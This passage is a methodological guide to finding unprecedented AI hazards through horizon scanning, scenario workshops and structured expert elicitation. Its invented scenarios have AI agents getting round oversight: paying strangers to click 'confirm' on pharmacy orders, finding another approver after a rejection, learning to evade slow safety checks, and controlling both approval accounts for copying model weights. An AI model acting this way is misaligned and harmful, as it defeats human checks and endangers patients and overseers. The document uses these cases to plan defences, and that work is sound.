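*A Horizon Scan of AI and Higher Education*, by Beard, Roehrick and colleagues, describes the most useful scan to copy. The organisers briefed participants on where AI might go and gave them five scenarios to stimulate ideas, and 21 people submitted 72 issues in total. Participants each rated ten issues for likelihood, timescale and novelty. In September 2025 the organisers held two online workshops. They made good use of participants' time by reserving the second for the issues that most needed discussion: the most speculative, the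 most disputed, and those that might be duplicates or already known.

The 14 issues on the final list include AI companions becoming students' main educational relationship and universities ceasing to exist as physical places. They also include students failing to learn basic skills because they hand their thinking to AI. Beard and colleagues cite "growing evidence" for this, so it was hardly a new issue by late 2025. It probably stayed on the list partly because the last round of scoring asked about importance and timescale but not novelty. The organisers also used the first 11 replies in that round to cut the list from 40 issues to 31, which gave participants who answered quickly more influence over which issues stayed.

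Horizon scans can be slow. For their scan of military uses of AI to enhance human performance, Hereth and colleagues held a workshop in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT appeared, and published the results in December 2025. In *The potential for AI to revolutionize conservation*, Reynolds, Beery and colleagues looked mainly for benefits. The cybersecurity scan described in Joinson's *CRANE Technology Trends Presentation* (2026) covers many technologies besides AI.

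| Scan | Participants | Issues at start and end | What participants scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beard and colleagues: AI in higher education | 27 | 72 to 14 | Likelihood, timescale and novelty; later importance and timescale |
| Hereth and colleagues: military AI and human enhancement | 33 | 62 to 12 | Plausibility, novelty and impact |
| Reynolds and colleagues: uses of AI in conservation | 27 | 104 to 21 | Impact and likelihood |
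| Joinson: technologies that affect cybersecurity | 45, then 26 | 63 to 32 | Impact; later need for research and usefulness to attackers |

### Where to look, how often, and what counts as new

*Horizon scanning for European wild pollinators* drew on conversations with colleagues inside and outside the field, as well as social media, news, blogs, podcasts, official reports and recent papers. An AI developer could add security forums, newly released agent tools and unusual support requests from its customers. Conversations matter because much early information isn't online, or is behind a paywall or on a company's internal network.

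Language models can read far more than any panel of experts. The World Economic Forum's *Top 10 Emerging Technologies of 2026* (2026) replaced its expert survey with a system in which three models nominate technologies from a publisher's article data and industry news. Such a system may be a good way to widen the pool of candidates, but it would probably miss anything those sources have not covered. A developer that scans with its own model also relies on the judgement of the system whose hazards it is trying to find.

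The conservation scan is annual. *Emerging Technology Trends to Watch in 2026* (Stockwell, Lloyd and Janjeva, 2026) reports that the Alan Turing Institute's security centre meets government and industry partners every quarter to discuss technology trends. An Australian biosecurity system sends its users a daily digest. A year between scans is too long for AI, since a developer may release several models in that time. The developer would probably do better to collect signals continuously and score them each quarter, with an extra round before any large change in what its agents can access.

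Wintle and colleagues report that participants gravitate towards well-known, important issues even when the organisers ask for novel ones. Their remedy is to ask each participant whether they have heard of the issue, and to exclude issues that most participants know.

Excluding familiar issues works for a journal article, but it could go wrong for a risk register. A hazard can be widely reported and still never have happened, and each participant may assume that a colleague has already entered it. Before excluding a familiar issue, somebody should check that the register contains it.

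### False alarms and missed signals

Acting early on a possible hazard may prove unnecessary, but waiting for clear evidence may leave no time to act. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls this the "evidence dilemma", a term it takes from the International AI Safety Report. Anyone who sets the threshold for a scan has to choose which error to risk.

Suppose a developer collects 200 signals in a quarter, and five of them later turn out to point to serious hazards. Someone spends two days researching each signal that passes the first scoring.

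| | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Signals researched | 10 | 40 |
| Serious hazards found | 2 | 4 |
| False alarms | 8 | 36 |
| Serious hazards missed | 3 | 1 |
| Days of research | 20 | 80 |

With the loose threshold, nine out of ten investigations find no serious hazard, and the staff who do them will complain. But the extra 60 days of work find two more serious hazards, and 30 days per hazard is worth spending if either could kill people. The strict threshold would be better if every signal that passed delayed a launch by a week, because the loose one would then cause 28 more weeks of needless delay, and managers would soon stop listening to the scanners. A developer should therefore set a low threshold for investigating a signal and a higher one for disruptive actions such as delaying a launch.

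The rule for combining scores also matters. In the cybersecurity scan, a technology passed the first round if its average score was above 3.5 or if more than 10% of respondents ranked it first. With 45 responses, five people who ranked a technology first could keep it on the list even if everyone else rated it low.

Nobody knows at the time which five signals are serious. The developer can keep the rejected signals and reread them a year later, which would take perhaps a day for 160 short notes. This would uncover some of the serious signals it missed, but not hazards that nobody submitted. The misses are unlikely to be random. *Tacit Signal Infrastructure* (2026) cites research suggesting that organisations overlook signals that conflict with their assumptions, routines or decision structures. For example, a company whose safeguards depend on human confirmation has a reason to find the odd-jobs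 website implausible.

### Who has to act on the results

The European Food Safety Authority decides what to do about each signal and records the decision. *Horizon Scanning Report* (Bottex and Maggiore, 2025) lists 12 signals that the Authority handled in the second half of 2025. It had already dealt with six, dropped four and was still analysing two. One of the two was AI-designed proteins that could evade the software that screens for biological threats. The Authority noted that no method existed for assessing such a protein when its sequence matches nothing in existing databases.

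The Authority's staff took the list to its Advisory Forum and asked for comments on how they had classified the signals. They also told members what sort of signal to send in, such as one that existing regulation does not cover or that would require the Authority to build new expertise. The weak point is that the report gives no reasons for dropping the four signals. A proper rejection log would include those reasons.

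Australia's biosecurity system provides a rare example of a scan that clearly changed policy. The scan picked up a report of oyster herpes virus at a British farm that had bought used equipment from a diseased farm in France. Further work showed that businesses closed by the disease were selling their equipment abroad, and the government began to require decontamination of all used aquaculture equipment on arrival.

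Scans that nobody asked for are more likely to go unused, because it can be unclear who should act on them. Wintle and colleagues suggest that a busy policymaker may manage to read only 15 to 20 half-page summaries. An AI developer could send the shortlist to its head of risk, who would have two weeks to accept, reject or investigate each item.

Regulators also need someone to do the scanning. In 2025, nobody at the EU AI Office had that job, which the chairs of the European Commission's Safety and Security Chapter blamed on a small staff constantly facing urgent deadlines. In Britain, Horton (2026) reports in *UK urged to broaden AI strategy beyond scaling race* that the Turing Institute's security centre has called for a standing, cross-disciplinary group to assess AI for national security.

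### Signs of an empty scan

A newsletter is the most common way to scan without consequences, because no recipient has to act on it. An auditor can pick three items from an issue about a year old and ask the recipients what they decided. If nobody remembers the items and no file contains a decision, the scan had no effect. English health researchers did a larger version of this check on their own work. *Closing the loop between horizon scanning and health technology assessment* traces what happened to the topics they passed on for national appraisal between 2017 and 2021.

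Auditors can easily detect old news by checking the dates in news archives. If most of the "emerging" issues had been in national newspapers for months before the scan, the scanners probably either copied them or scored them for importance and forgot to score novelty. One or two such issues are only weak evidence of this, since the Authority's list of reviewed sources includes a popular article about the AI-designed proteins.

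If a participant gives every issue on their score sheet 500, the standard deviation is zero and their Z scores can't be calculated, so the organisers should have noticed. Varied scores don't prove that a participant thought about the issues, because some scans, including the one by Hereth and colleagues, require a different score for every issue.

The auditor should also compare the sheets. Kendall's W measures how far several people agree in their rankings, from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). People in a varied group normally share some opinions but differ on many others. A W close to 1 across 20 people and 70 issues therefore suggests that they saw each other's scores or that somebody filled in the sheets for them. A W near 0 may mean that people understood the criteria differently.

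*Reporting Horizon Scanning Studies* notes that the field lacks standard guidance on reporting how scanners identify, select and prioritise what they find, so the auditor should ask for the working files: dated submissions, both rounds of scores, and the notes of the people who researched each issue. Those notes are the most revealing. If they show that a sceptic found an issue was five years old, and its score fell in the second round, somebody did the research and the group took notice. The discussion probably made no difference if no score moved between the rounds.

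## Running a scenario workshop

A scenario workshop starts from a condition that a horizon scan might find, such as the website where AI agents pay strangers to click "confirm". The group describes, step by step, how that condition could lead to harm and who could get hurt. The steps matter more than the finished story, because any of them may be a hazard that could also cause harm in other ways.

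### From a starting condition to a harm

Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) write in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that a well-formed scenario names the triggering event, the conditions that must already hold, the later events in causal order, the points where a safeguard might work or fail, and the final harm. They add that published AI scenarios don't usually cover the whole chain.

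A group can work forwards by asking what would happen next. In a Futures Wheel, people write a development in the middle of a sheet and add rings of consequences around it. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) describes a version in which people add a consequence to the first ring only if everyone agrees it is plausible. A group searching for unprecedented hazards should drop this rule, just as it should ignore vote counts.

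As an invented example, suppose the developer sells an agent that orders stock for pharmacies, and a pharmacist has to confirm any order of a restricted drug. Six people start from there, with the odd-jobs website in mind, and produce this chain in an hour and a half:

| Step | Safeguard that might stop it | Candidate hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The pharmacist is busy, so the agent pays a stranger to click "confirm" | A login that only the pharmacist has | Agents buy approvals from strangers, and patients get drugs that no pharmacist checked |
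| 2. The log records that a human confirmed the order | A log that names the person | Logs hide who approved an order, so staff miss a run of bad orders until patients fall ill |
| 3. The developer trains its next model on orders that went through quickly | A review of the training data | Training on fast results teaches agents to get round slow safety checks, and people come to harm wherever those checks protected them |
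| 4. An agent orders tablets ten times too strong, a stranger confirms, and patients take them | A check at the counter | Counter staff check less carefully because they think a colleague approved the order, and patients get the wrong dose |

Step 3 is probably the best hazard the group found, since it has little to do with pharmacies or the website. If the group had handed over only the finished story, a reader could have dismissed the story as far-fetched and missed that hazard.

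The group can also choose a harm and work backwards to its possible causes. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) lists six losses for a frontier developer, including loss of proprietary information and loss of human control over the company's codebase. All six are losses to the company, so a group using only this list would never start from a poisoned patient. The paper's prompts are more useful. One is to consider what could go wrong when whoever is in charge has the right information and gives the right instruction, but the instruction never takes effect. In the pharmacy, a pharmacist might reject an order, and the agent might then find somebody else to approve it.

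A bow-tie diagram combines the two directions. It has an unwanted event in the middle, causes on the left, consequences on the right and safeguards in between. In the interviews for *The Perils of Agency* (2026), people who build AI agents filled one in for a risk they had already tried to reduce. A workshop can use the same diagram but should put an unfamiliar event in the middle, such as step 3.

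### Talking it through or playing it out

The six people in the example wrote a story together, whereas in a tabletop exercise they would act it out. Each person plays a character, a facilitator announces events as time passes, and the players decide what to do using only the information their characters would have.

One player might be the developer's on-call engineer. Twenty minutes into the exercise, a pharmacist complains about an order she never approved. The engineer checks the log, sees the order recorded as confirmed by a human, and closes the complaint. People writing the story would probably have assumed the engineer would investigate. The exercise produces a new candidate hazard: staff dismiss true complaints because a log contradicts them.

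A group can write several chains in the time it takes to play one, and the players mostly explore a situation the designer has already thought of. It makes sense to write chains first, then play only those that depend on how people react to one another or how quickly they act.

### Valuable uses first, then misuse, then remedies

*Violet Teaming in Practice* (Batalis, Connors and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot workshop that falls between the two formats. It covered AI for biosurveillance that looks for any organism that might cause disease, not just those on a list. The organisers split participants into groups of four or five and tried to include in each a biosurveillance researcher, a technical expert, someone who had run or advised government programmes, and a security expert. The paper doesn't give the total number of participants.

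Each group followed one hypothetical technology through three sessions of about an hour:

1. As advisers to the US Department of Defense, they chose the AI capabilities that would help biosurveillance most.
2. As a well-funded group planning a biological attack, they decided whether those capabilities were worth acquiring.
3. As government programme managers, they planned how to introduce the capabilities and deal with the weaknesses they had just found.

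Groups in the misuse session unexpectedly found that AI that helps people design pathogens, which had been the focus of public debate, would make an attacker's work slower and more complicated. They thought it more realistic that an attacker would corrupt the system's data to create false alarms, which could distract from a real attack or destroy trust in the system. To guard against faked laboratory results, a related threat, one group proposed that officials telephone the laboratory before acting.

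Batalis and colleagues report that participants discussed misuse more candidly because they knew from the start that they would later get to fix the problems. This is the organisers' own impression of a workshop they designed and moderated, and they had no comparison group and did not measure candour. Their explanation is plausible, since people can criticise a colleague's project more easily when the criticism won't end it. But the role play could equally explain any added candour, because participants pretending to be terrorists had less need to be polite about the product.

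The sequence has a drawback for a developer looking for reasons not to launch, because by the third session the groups had an incentive to rescue a capability they had picked as valuable. The organisers count this as a strength, and recommend the format for technologies that people want regardless of the risks. A developer that uses it before a launch decision should add a fourth question, asking what finding would make the group abandon the capability. It should also add a session on accidents, because the pharmacy chain involves no attacker and a session about attackers would probably have missed it.

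The organisers left some details of the misuse scenario open. Groups sometimes lost time debating what to focus on, but these open discussions also produced the most valuable new ideas. A tighter scenario suits a later session because it makes it easier to compare groups and test a particular design.

### Dark speculation

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) attributes the gaps in lists of catastrophes partly to the "Lucretius problem", the tendency to believe that nothing worse can happen than what has already happened. Insurers often know what could go wrong but not how likely it is. The paper argues that with frontier AI, nobody can even list the events that need probabilities.

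The proposal called dark speculation sorts catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined, and those that "God alone knows". It aims to move events steadily from the last group into the imagined one. One set of people writes detailed stories of catastrophe, and another estimates how likely and how costly each would be.

The workshop is modelled on a real exercise in which a US government programme for terrorism insurance asked insurers to imagine a kind of attack that had never happened. In the scenario, a car bomb spreads radioactive material from a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 o'clock on a particular Tuesday, with the wind from the south-west. The insurers had to estimate their losses from property damage, interrupted business and workers' compensation claims.

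The proposed procedure has six steps:

1. An agency, which could be an insurer, a non-profit or a government body, writes one narrative.
2. A separate community of underwriters, the people who assess risks for insurers, estimates the probability of the event over a given period and the loss if it happens.
3. Meanwhile, the underwriters watch real events and update their estimates for those.
4. The agency combines everything into a new estimate of the total risk from events that people have observed or imagined so far.
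5. It publishes the narrative and the estimates.
6. It writes another narrative, and the cycle repeats.

A narrative has to describe the setting, the actors (people, machines or nature), what each does, and every relevant step in order. The most useful narratives also contain a turning point, where a different action would have prevented the loss. In one of the paper's examples, a terrorist asks an AI model to design a poison for an attack on the New York subway. The request is a turning point because it could trigger a search of laboratories that hold the ingredients.

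The arithmetic behind the estimates is simple at its core. If λ is the number of such events expected per year and ξ is the average loss from one, the expected yearly loss is λξ. An analyst who never speculates will still notice some share π of the imagined risk, and so falls short by:

*shortfall* = (1 − π) × λ × ξ

Suppose the underwriters expect one event every fifty years with an average loss of $10 billion, or $200 million a year. An analyst who notices a tenth of this risk underestimates it by $180 million a year. But the formula measures this shortfall against the underwriters' estimate, so it cannot show that the estimate is right. Carpenter and colleagues allow for errors in the estimated losses but assume that these errors average out to zero.

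They proved several results about this model and illustrated it with examples, but they didn't run the procedure. The Atlanta exercise is only partial support, because its questions were mainly about losses, and it doesn't show that underwriters can put a sensible probability on something unprecedented. Carpenter and colleagues accept that the best test would be to try the procedure.

They also list problems common to all workshops. Writers may favour events that are dramatic or that resemble stories they already know. A misaligned AI system could avoid the harms that people have written about and choose others. Although the fifth step is to publish the narratives, this is a reason to keep some of them private. A developer that does so for this reason should still let its auditor read them.

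### Why a detailed story feels likelier than it is

The main objection to scenarios is that detail makes them more convincing and less probable. Take the pharmacy chain, and suppose these are the right chances for the coming year, each assuming that the earlier steps have happened:

- An agent buys an approval from a stranger: 20%
- Nobody notices from the log: 50%
- Training spreads the habit to the next model: 10%
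- Patients take tablets of the wrong strength as a result: 10%

The whole story has a probability of 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or one in a thousand. Adding a step can only lower this probability or leave it unchanged, since the story needs every step. But because the steps explain one another, the full story can seem more likely than the bare statement that an agent buys an approval. Judging a combination of events more probable than one of its parts is the conjunction error. Vividness makes this worse because, as Touzet and colleagues point out, people tend to overrate the probability of events that come easily to mind.

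The usual reply is that scenarios are for finding hazards, and somebody else can estimate their likelihood later. That works if the group hands over each step separately. The full story has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening, but its first step has a 20% chance and could lead to harm in ways nobody described.

A scenario is less convincing if the people who spent an afternoon writing it also rate its likelihood or brief the executives. Carpenter and colleagues separate the writers from the underwriters, who make the estimates, so that the underwriters can treat a frightening story sceptically. However, the benefit depends on the paper's assumption that underwriters' errors shrink as the imagined catastrophe grows. If the underwriters are as anxious as the writers, the process could lead a regulator to delay or ban a technology without good cause.

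Estimators also need a question less detailed than the story. The chance of a bomb on one corner at 11 o'clock on one Tuesday is practically zero, so estimating it isn't useful. In the pharmacy case, the developer could ask a separate panel how likely it is that an agent will obtain a safety approval from someone with no authority to give it.

### A language model at the table

Companies already use language models to suggest harms, and Govers and colleagues tested whether this helps a team. They developed an AI tool in five workshops with 28 people, then compared teams with and without it in ten more workshops with 54 people. Six of the ten teams assessed a chatbot companion, using a Futures Wheel, free-form brainstorming or empathy mapping, in which people describe what someone affected by the system sees, hears, thinks and feels. The other four used only the Futures Wheel and empathy mapping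 to assess a system that monitors and allocates kidneys for transplant.

Five raters then scored each idea. These are the results for risks:

| | Chatbot, with AI | Chatbot, without | Kidneys, with AI | Kidneys, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks listed | 96 | 80 | 46 | 42 |
| Plausibility (1–5) | 3.86 | 3.56 | 3.70 | 3.65 |
| Severity (1–5) | 3.56 | 3.30 | 3.51 | 3.53 |
| Specific to this use (1–3) | 1.89 | 1.87 | 1.96 | 1.75 |
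| Novelty (1–3) | 1.83 | 1.80 | 1.80 | 1.70 |

AI-assisted teams produced 48% more ideas about the chatbot, but that figure includes benefits and remedies. They listed only 20% more risks. Those risks were rated more plausible and more severe but not significantly more novel, and novelty is what a search for unprecedented hazards needs most. For the kidney system, only specificity improved significantly among these risk ratings. Each combination of subject, method and tool had only one team, so an unusually good or bad team could have shifted any of these results.

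People in the chatbot teams with AI also felt less anxious, more confident in assessing risks and more willing to recommend the chatbot. In a hazard search this could be a warning sign, like students' rise in confidence when they proposed fixes in the pre-mortem experiments.

Teams mostly turned to the tool when they ran out of ideas or time, and one participant said that under pressure they became "less critical of what the tool said". An early version annoyed people by offering ideas unprompted, and one of them called it patronising. Fewer than a quarter of the final ideas came directly from the tool. The risks it suggested were mainly about what models can do, whereas people thought more about slow effects on whole systems. The tool ran on GPT-4.1 in mid-2025, so a current model might do better, particularly on the kidney system.

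In a more recent paper from the same laboratory, *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*, Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026) had language models play parents, regulators, pharmacists and others with an interest in a chatbot companion, and pass ideas to one another. The most novel ideas came from characters who connected otherwise separate groups. A simulated parent, for example, warned that a child might rely on the chatbot and fail to develop real friendships, although earlier research had already described this harm. When the characters formed a corporate hierarchy, their ideas were less novel.

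However, the machines' ideas matched only 108 (44%) of the 244 risks that 45 human practitioners had listed. Zhou and colleagues also scored a machine's idea only if it matched a human one, so a hazard that only a machine found would have received no score.

In a second experiment, 40 young chatbot users in 11 teams drew Futures Wheels, starting from either the practitioners' list of risks or the machines' list. Teams with the machines' list found more risks, especially social and environmental ones. Every team started with a list, so the experiment didn't test whether a list is better than a blank sheet.

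For now, a developer should treat a language model as a reference to consult late in the session. The group writes its own chains first, then asks the model which steps or affected people the group has missed, leaving enough time to argue about the answers. The notes should mark every idea from the model, so that an auditor doesn't mistake the output of a single prompt for the views of eight people.

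### Tools that look up past incidents

Some tools start from past incidents. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) presents a system that ranks 2,034 incidents by relevance to a description of a new AI product, then generates scenarios of how something similar could happen again. For a digital wallet, the system retrieved a case in which users of a chatbot service could see other people's private conversations.

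GPT-4o rated the system's suggestions more relevant than those of a simple text search in 86.2% of comparisons. GPT-4o had also produced the relevance scores used to train the system, though it agreed with a human rater on 43 of 50 sampled pairs. In a separate study, 21 people rated their risk assessment plans more highly after using the system, but the study had no control group.

An incident lookup tool can keep a team from repeating a known failure, but it has nothing to retrieve for a hazard that has never occurred. Fixed lists of harms have a similar limit. *ECHO* (Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali, 2025) asked 251 people and a language model to choose from set harm categories for short stories about biased AI. This method can reveal a new link between a bias and a harm, but not a new kind of harm. In a scenario workshop, a lookup tool is probably most useful at the end, when the team can compare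 candidate hazards with past incidents and learn from any close match.

### Records, and signs of a scripted session

The file should contain the starting condition as participants first read it, the drafts of each chain, the branches the group dropped, and each candidate hazard with the step it came from. For a tabletop exercise, it should also include the designer's plan and a timed log of what the facilitator announced and what the players decided. An online whiteboard with a version history is especially useful because it shows who added or deleted what, and when.

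The auditor should compare the designer's plan with the log of what happened. In the biosurveillance pilot, groups explored possibilities the organisers had not imagined. Policy experts also pointed out that one proposal needed legal powers the agency in the scenario didn't have, so the group changed it. Real sessions usually contain a few moments like this. If every player in the log does what the plan predicted, either the players had no real choices or somebody wrote the log from the plan.

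The clearest sign of a scripted workshop is a storyline and conclusion circulated beforehand. Background reading is fine, and Batalis and colleagues wished they had provided more of it, because people from different fields struggled to follow one another. The auditor should therefore check whether the advance papers describe only the starting condition or also the ending. Draft minutes or "lessons learned" slides written before the session would be hard to explain innocently.

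Other signs are weaker. If every candidate hazard was already in the register, the group may have searched and found nothing new, or may have done no more than write the scenarios the EU Code requires for listed risks. If the facilitator announced the same events whatever the players decided, the session may have been a drill to practise an emergency plan. Drills are legitimate and need a fixed story, but the company shouldn't count one as a search for new hazards.

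The auditor can also ask two participants separately where the scenario nearly went a different way. People who built a scenario together usually remember arguing about it, even if they disagree about who won.

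## Eliciting judgements from experts

The pharmacy workshop left it to a separate panel to estimate how likely an agent is to obtain a safety approval from someone with no authority to give it. Structured expert elicitation suits such questions and has three well-known versions. Delphi keeps the experts apart, IDEA lets them talk between two private estimates, and Cooke's classical model gives more weight to experts who did well on test questions.

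All of them need a precise question. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, advise analysts to describe a thought experiment, a measurement that somebody could make in principle but not in practice. The developer could ask, "Of the next 10,000 approvals our agents obtain, how many will come from someone with no authority to give them?" Somebody could in principle count those approvals, so experts who disagree are at least answering the same question.

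### Delphi

*Scalable Delphi* (2026) traces the method to a 1963 paper by Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer. It works like this:

1. The organiser sends every expert the same questions, and each expert answers alone, with reasons.
2. The organiser removes the names and sends everyone the spread of estimates and the reasons.
3. Each expert revises their estimate or keeps it.
4. The organiser repeats steps 2 and 3 for a set number of rounds, or until the estimates stop moving.

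Because the experts never meet, a junior engineer can contradict a famous professor without knowing it. The weak point is the organiser's summary, which may be all that busy experts read of one another's arguments. People may also move towards the middle of the group's answers just because they can see it, and a minority view can then disappear without anybody having answered it.

### IDEA

IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, describe the steps:

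1. **Investigate.** Each expert studies the question and privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two extremes.
2. **Discuss.** A facilitator shows the group how the estimates compare, and the experts question one another's evidence and reasoning.
3. **Estimate.** Each expert privately gives a second set of numbers.
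4. **Aggregate.** The analyst combines the second estimates mathematically.

An engineer might answer the question about approvals with a lowest value of 0, a highest of 300, a best guess of 20 and 80% confidence. If she is well calibrated, about eight in ten of her 80% ranges will contain the true value.

The experts don't have to agree by the end of the discussion. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), which used IDEA to estimate how much language models help criminals deploy malware, says the discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording, encourage critical thinking and share evidence. In the pharmacy case, experts might differ on whether a pharmacy assistant counts as having authority, and the group could discover this in five minutes.

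Hemming and colleagues tested the protocol on 14 questions about the Great Barrier Reef, such as how many starfish there would be at one reef and on how many days the water would be warmer than 28°C. They randomly divided 76 people with varying expertise into eight groups. The groups' pooled estimates were almost always closer than individuals' estimates to the figures later measured, and the second round of estimates was more accurate than the first. The results are encouraging, but they concern quantities that monitoring programmes measure regularly, unlike unprecedented hazards, which nobody has measured yet.

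IDEA can also be a lot of work for experts. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applied it to several kinds of AI-assisted cybercrime. One ransomware model had ten risk factors, each with five levels of AI capability, so every expert had to give 50 best guesses, each with a range and a written reason. Their reasons are probably short by the fortieth estimate. A developer would do better to ask about a few hazards at a time and, as *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) recommends, spend the discussion on the estimates that differ most.

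### Cooke's classical model

Delphi and IDEA usually count every expert equally. Roger Cooke, who began publishing on the problem in 1987, proposed that experts should earn their weight:

1. The analyst writes calibration questions, which come from the experts' own field and have answers that the experts don't know but the analyst knows or will learn.
2. For these questions and for the real ones, each expert gives a median and a 90% range. They should think that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below the range and a 5% chance of falling above it.
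3. The analyst scores each expert on the calibration questions.
4. The analyst uses the scores to weight the experts' answers to the real questions.

One panel of 48 experts on food-borne illness had to say how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The answer was 200.

Cooke's first score, statistical accuracy, measures how plausible an expert's results would be if their stated probabilities were right. Each true value should then have a 10% chance of falling outside the expert's range. With ten independent questions, the chance of three or more misses is 7%, the chance of four or more is 1.3%, and the chance of seven or more is about one in 100,000. An expert with seven misses is almost certainly overconfident. (The full score also checks whether the true values fall evenly on both sides of the medians.)

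An expert could pass this test by giving enormous ranges, so the second score, information, rewards narrow ones. The weight is proportional to the product:

*weight* ∝ *statistical accuracy* × *information*

In the usual version, experts whose accuracy falls below a cutoff get no weight at all. The numbers here are invented:

| Expert | Accuracy | Information | Product | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
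| A: wide ranges that usually contain the truth | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 60% |
| B: narrower ranges, a few more misses | 0.2 | 2 | 0.4 | 40% |
| C: very narrow ranges, mostly wrong | 0.00001 | 4 | 0.00004 | 0% |

C gains nothing from being precise because experts differ far more in accuracy than in precision. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reviewed 33 studies in which the best expert's accuracy score was typically 890,000 times the worst's.

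The analyst then has to average the experts' whole probability distributions. A common mistake is to average the ends of their ranges. If one expert says 0 to 1 and another says 10 to 11, averaging the ends gives 5 to 6, a narrow range that neither expert believes.

### Whether earned weights beat equal weights

In most of the studies that researchers have tested, they do, but the advantage depends on what counts as better.

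Analysts rarely learn the answers to the real questions, so researchers test the weights on calibration questions they have held back. With ten questions, they calculate weights from eight, test them on the other two, and repeat for all 45 pairs. Colson and Cooke found that earned weights outperformed equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. Cooke and colleagues later extended the comparison to 49 studies with 530 experts, and earned weights did better in 42.

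"Beat" here means a higher product of accuracy and information, the same product that sets the weights. On accuracy alone, earned weights did slightly worse, averaging 0.43 against 0.54 for equal weights. Their product was higher because their ranges were much narrower. A developer mainly worried that the true value will fall outside the range might reasonably prefer the wider ranges from equal weights.

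Cooke and colleagues also compared ways of making single-number predictions. Averaging the experts' medians gave a typical error 1.65 times as large as using the median of the performance-weighted distribution, and 1.46 times as large as using the median of the equally weighted one. So most of the improvement came from asking experts for ranges and combining them into one distribution, which a company can do without calibration questions.

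Differences in accuracy between experts seem to be more than luck. Cooke and colleagues randomly swapped answers among the members of each panel, 1,000 times per study, to see what luck alone would produce. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average accuracy was higher than that of 95% of the scrambled panels, whereas chance would predict only two or three such studies. About three quarters of the 530 experts failed the accuracy test at the usual 5% level, so a company shouldn't assume that a distinguished panel is well calibrated.

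Earlier tests were less favourable to earned weights. According to Colson and Cooke, Robert Clemen found that they did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could have been chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies, but none when they expanded the set to 40. Colson and Cooke reply that these tests, which removed one question at a time, were biased against earned weights. Cooke has a stake in the argument, but the data are public, so anyone can rerun the analysis.

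In a simulation in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026), simple performance weights clearly beat equal weights on new questions, whereas weights with an optimised cutoff gained little or nothing. A developer with good calibration questions should therefore probably use simple weights and report the equally weighted result next to them.

### Five experts, one of whom says 40%

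One candidate hazard from the pre-mortem of 14 May was "Two keys, one brain", in which agents come to control both accounts that must approve copying a model's weights. Suppose five experts privately estimate the chance that this will let an attacker take the weights within twelve months, and their estimates are 1%, 2%, 2%, 3% and 40%.

The median is 2% and the mean is 9.6%. The median would still be 2% if the fifth expert had said 90%. Her estimate does affect the mean, but nobody on the panel believes the resulting number. If the company acts on any severe hazard above 10%, it would do nothing whether it used the median or the mean.

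For ordinary forecasts, the median is a sensible choice. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) compared the median with the mean on questions that had since resolved. Among members of the public, the median had an error score of 0.145 against 0.159 for the mean. Among superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, the scores were nearly the same (0.111 against 0.112). But the median does well partly because outliers have little effect on it, and in a search for unprecedented hazards, an outlying estimate may come from the only person who has noticed one. Cooke's weights don't solve this either, because the fifth expert could receive no weight or nearly all of it, depending on how she did on the calibration questions.

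Neither summary includes her reason for saying 40%. She might have typed 40 instead of 4, or thought the question covered ten years. She might be pessimistic about everything. Or she might have read the plan more carefully than the others and seen that an agent answers for the second account whenever the on-call engineer takes more than ten minutes to reply. In that case, somebody can check the settings that afternoon, and the panel doesn't need a better average.

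The entry should therefore keep enough for a later reader to see what the disagreement was about:

| Field | What the entry retains |
|---|---|
| Question | Chance that an attacker takes model weights because agents control both approval accounts, 1 July to 30 June |
| Round 1 | A 1%, B 2%, C 2%, D 3%, E 40% |
| Round 2 | A 1%, B 15%, C 20%, D 3%, E 40% |
| Summary | Median rose from 2% to 15%; range 1% to 40% in both rounds |
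| Reason for the high estimate | E: an agent answers for the second account after ten minutes without a reply |
| Reason for the low estimates | A and D: believe the ten-minute rule covers only test accounts |
| Changes | B and C had not known about the rule |
| What would settle it | The access settings for the second account |
| Action | Head of infrastructure, by name, to check by 20 June; agents get no access to either account before then |

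If A and D turn out to be right, the company can lower the estimate and record why. If the register had kept only "likelihood 2%", nobody would have known what to check.

### 272 experts and 24 risks

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent Delphi study of AI risk, reported in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. Nine said they worked at a frontier AI company.

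For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They did this once assuming that nobody adds new safeguards, and again assuming that companies and governments adopt pragmatic, cost-effective ones. In the second and third rounds, they saw charts of everyone's earlier answers, the anonymous comments, and a summary of those comments.

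These are the average probabilities of catastrophe for the five risks with the highest expected severity:

| Risk | No new safeguards | Pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 5–10% |

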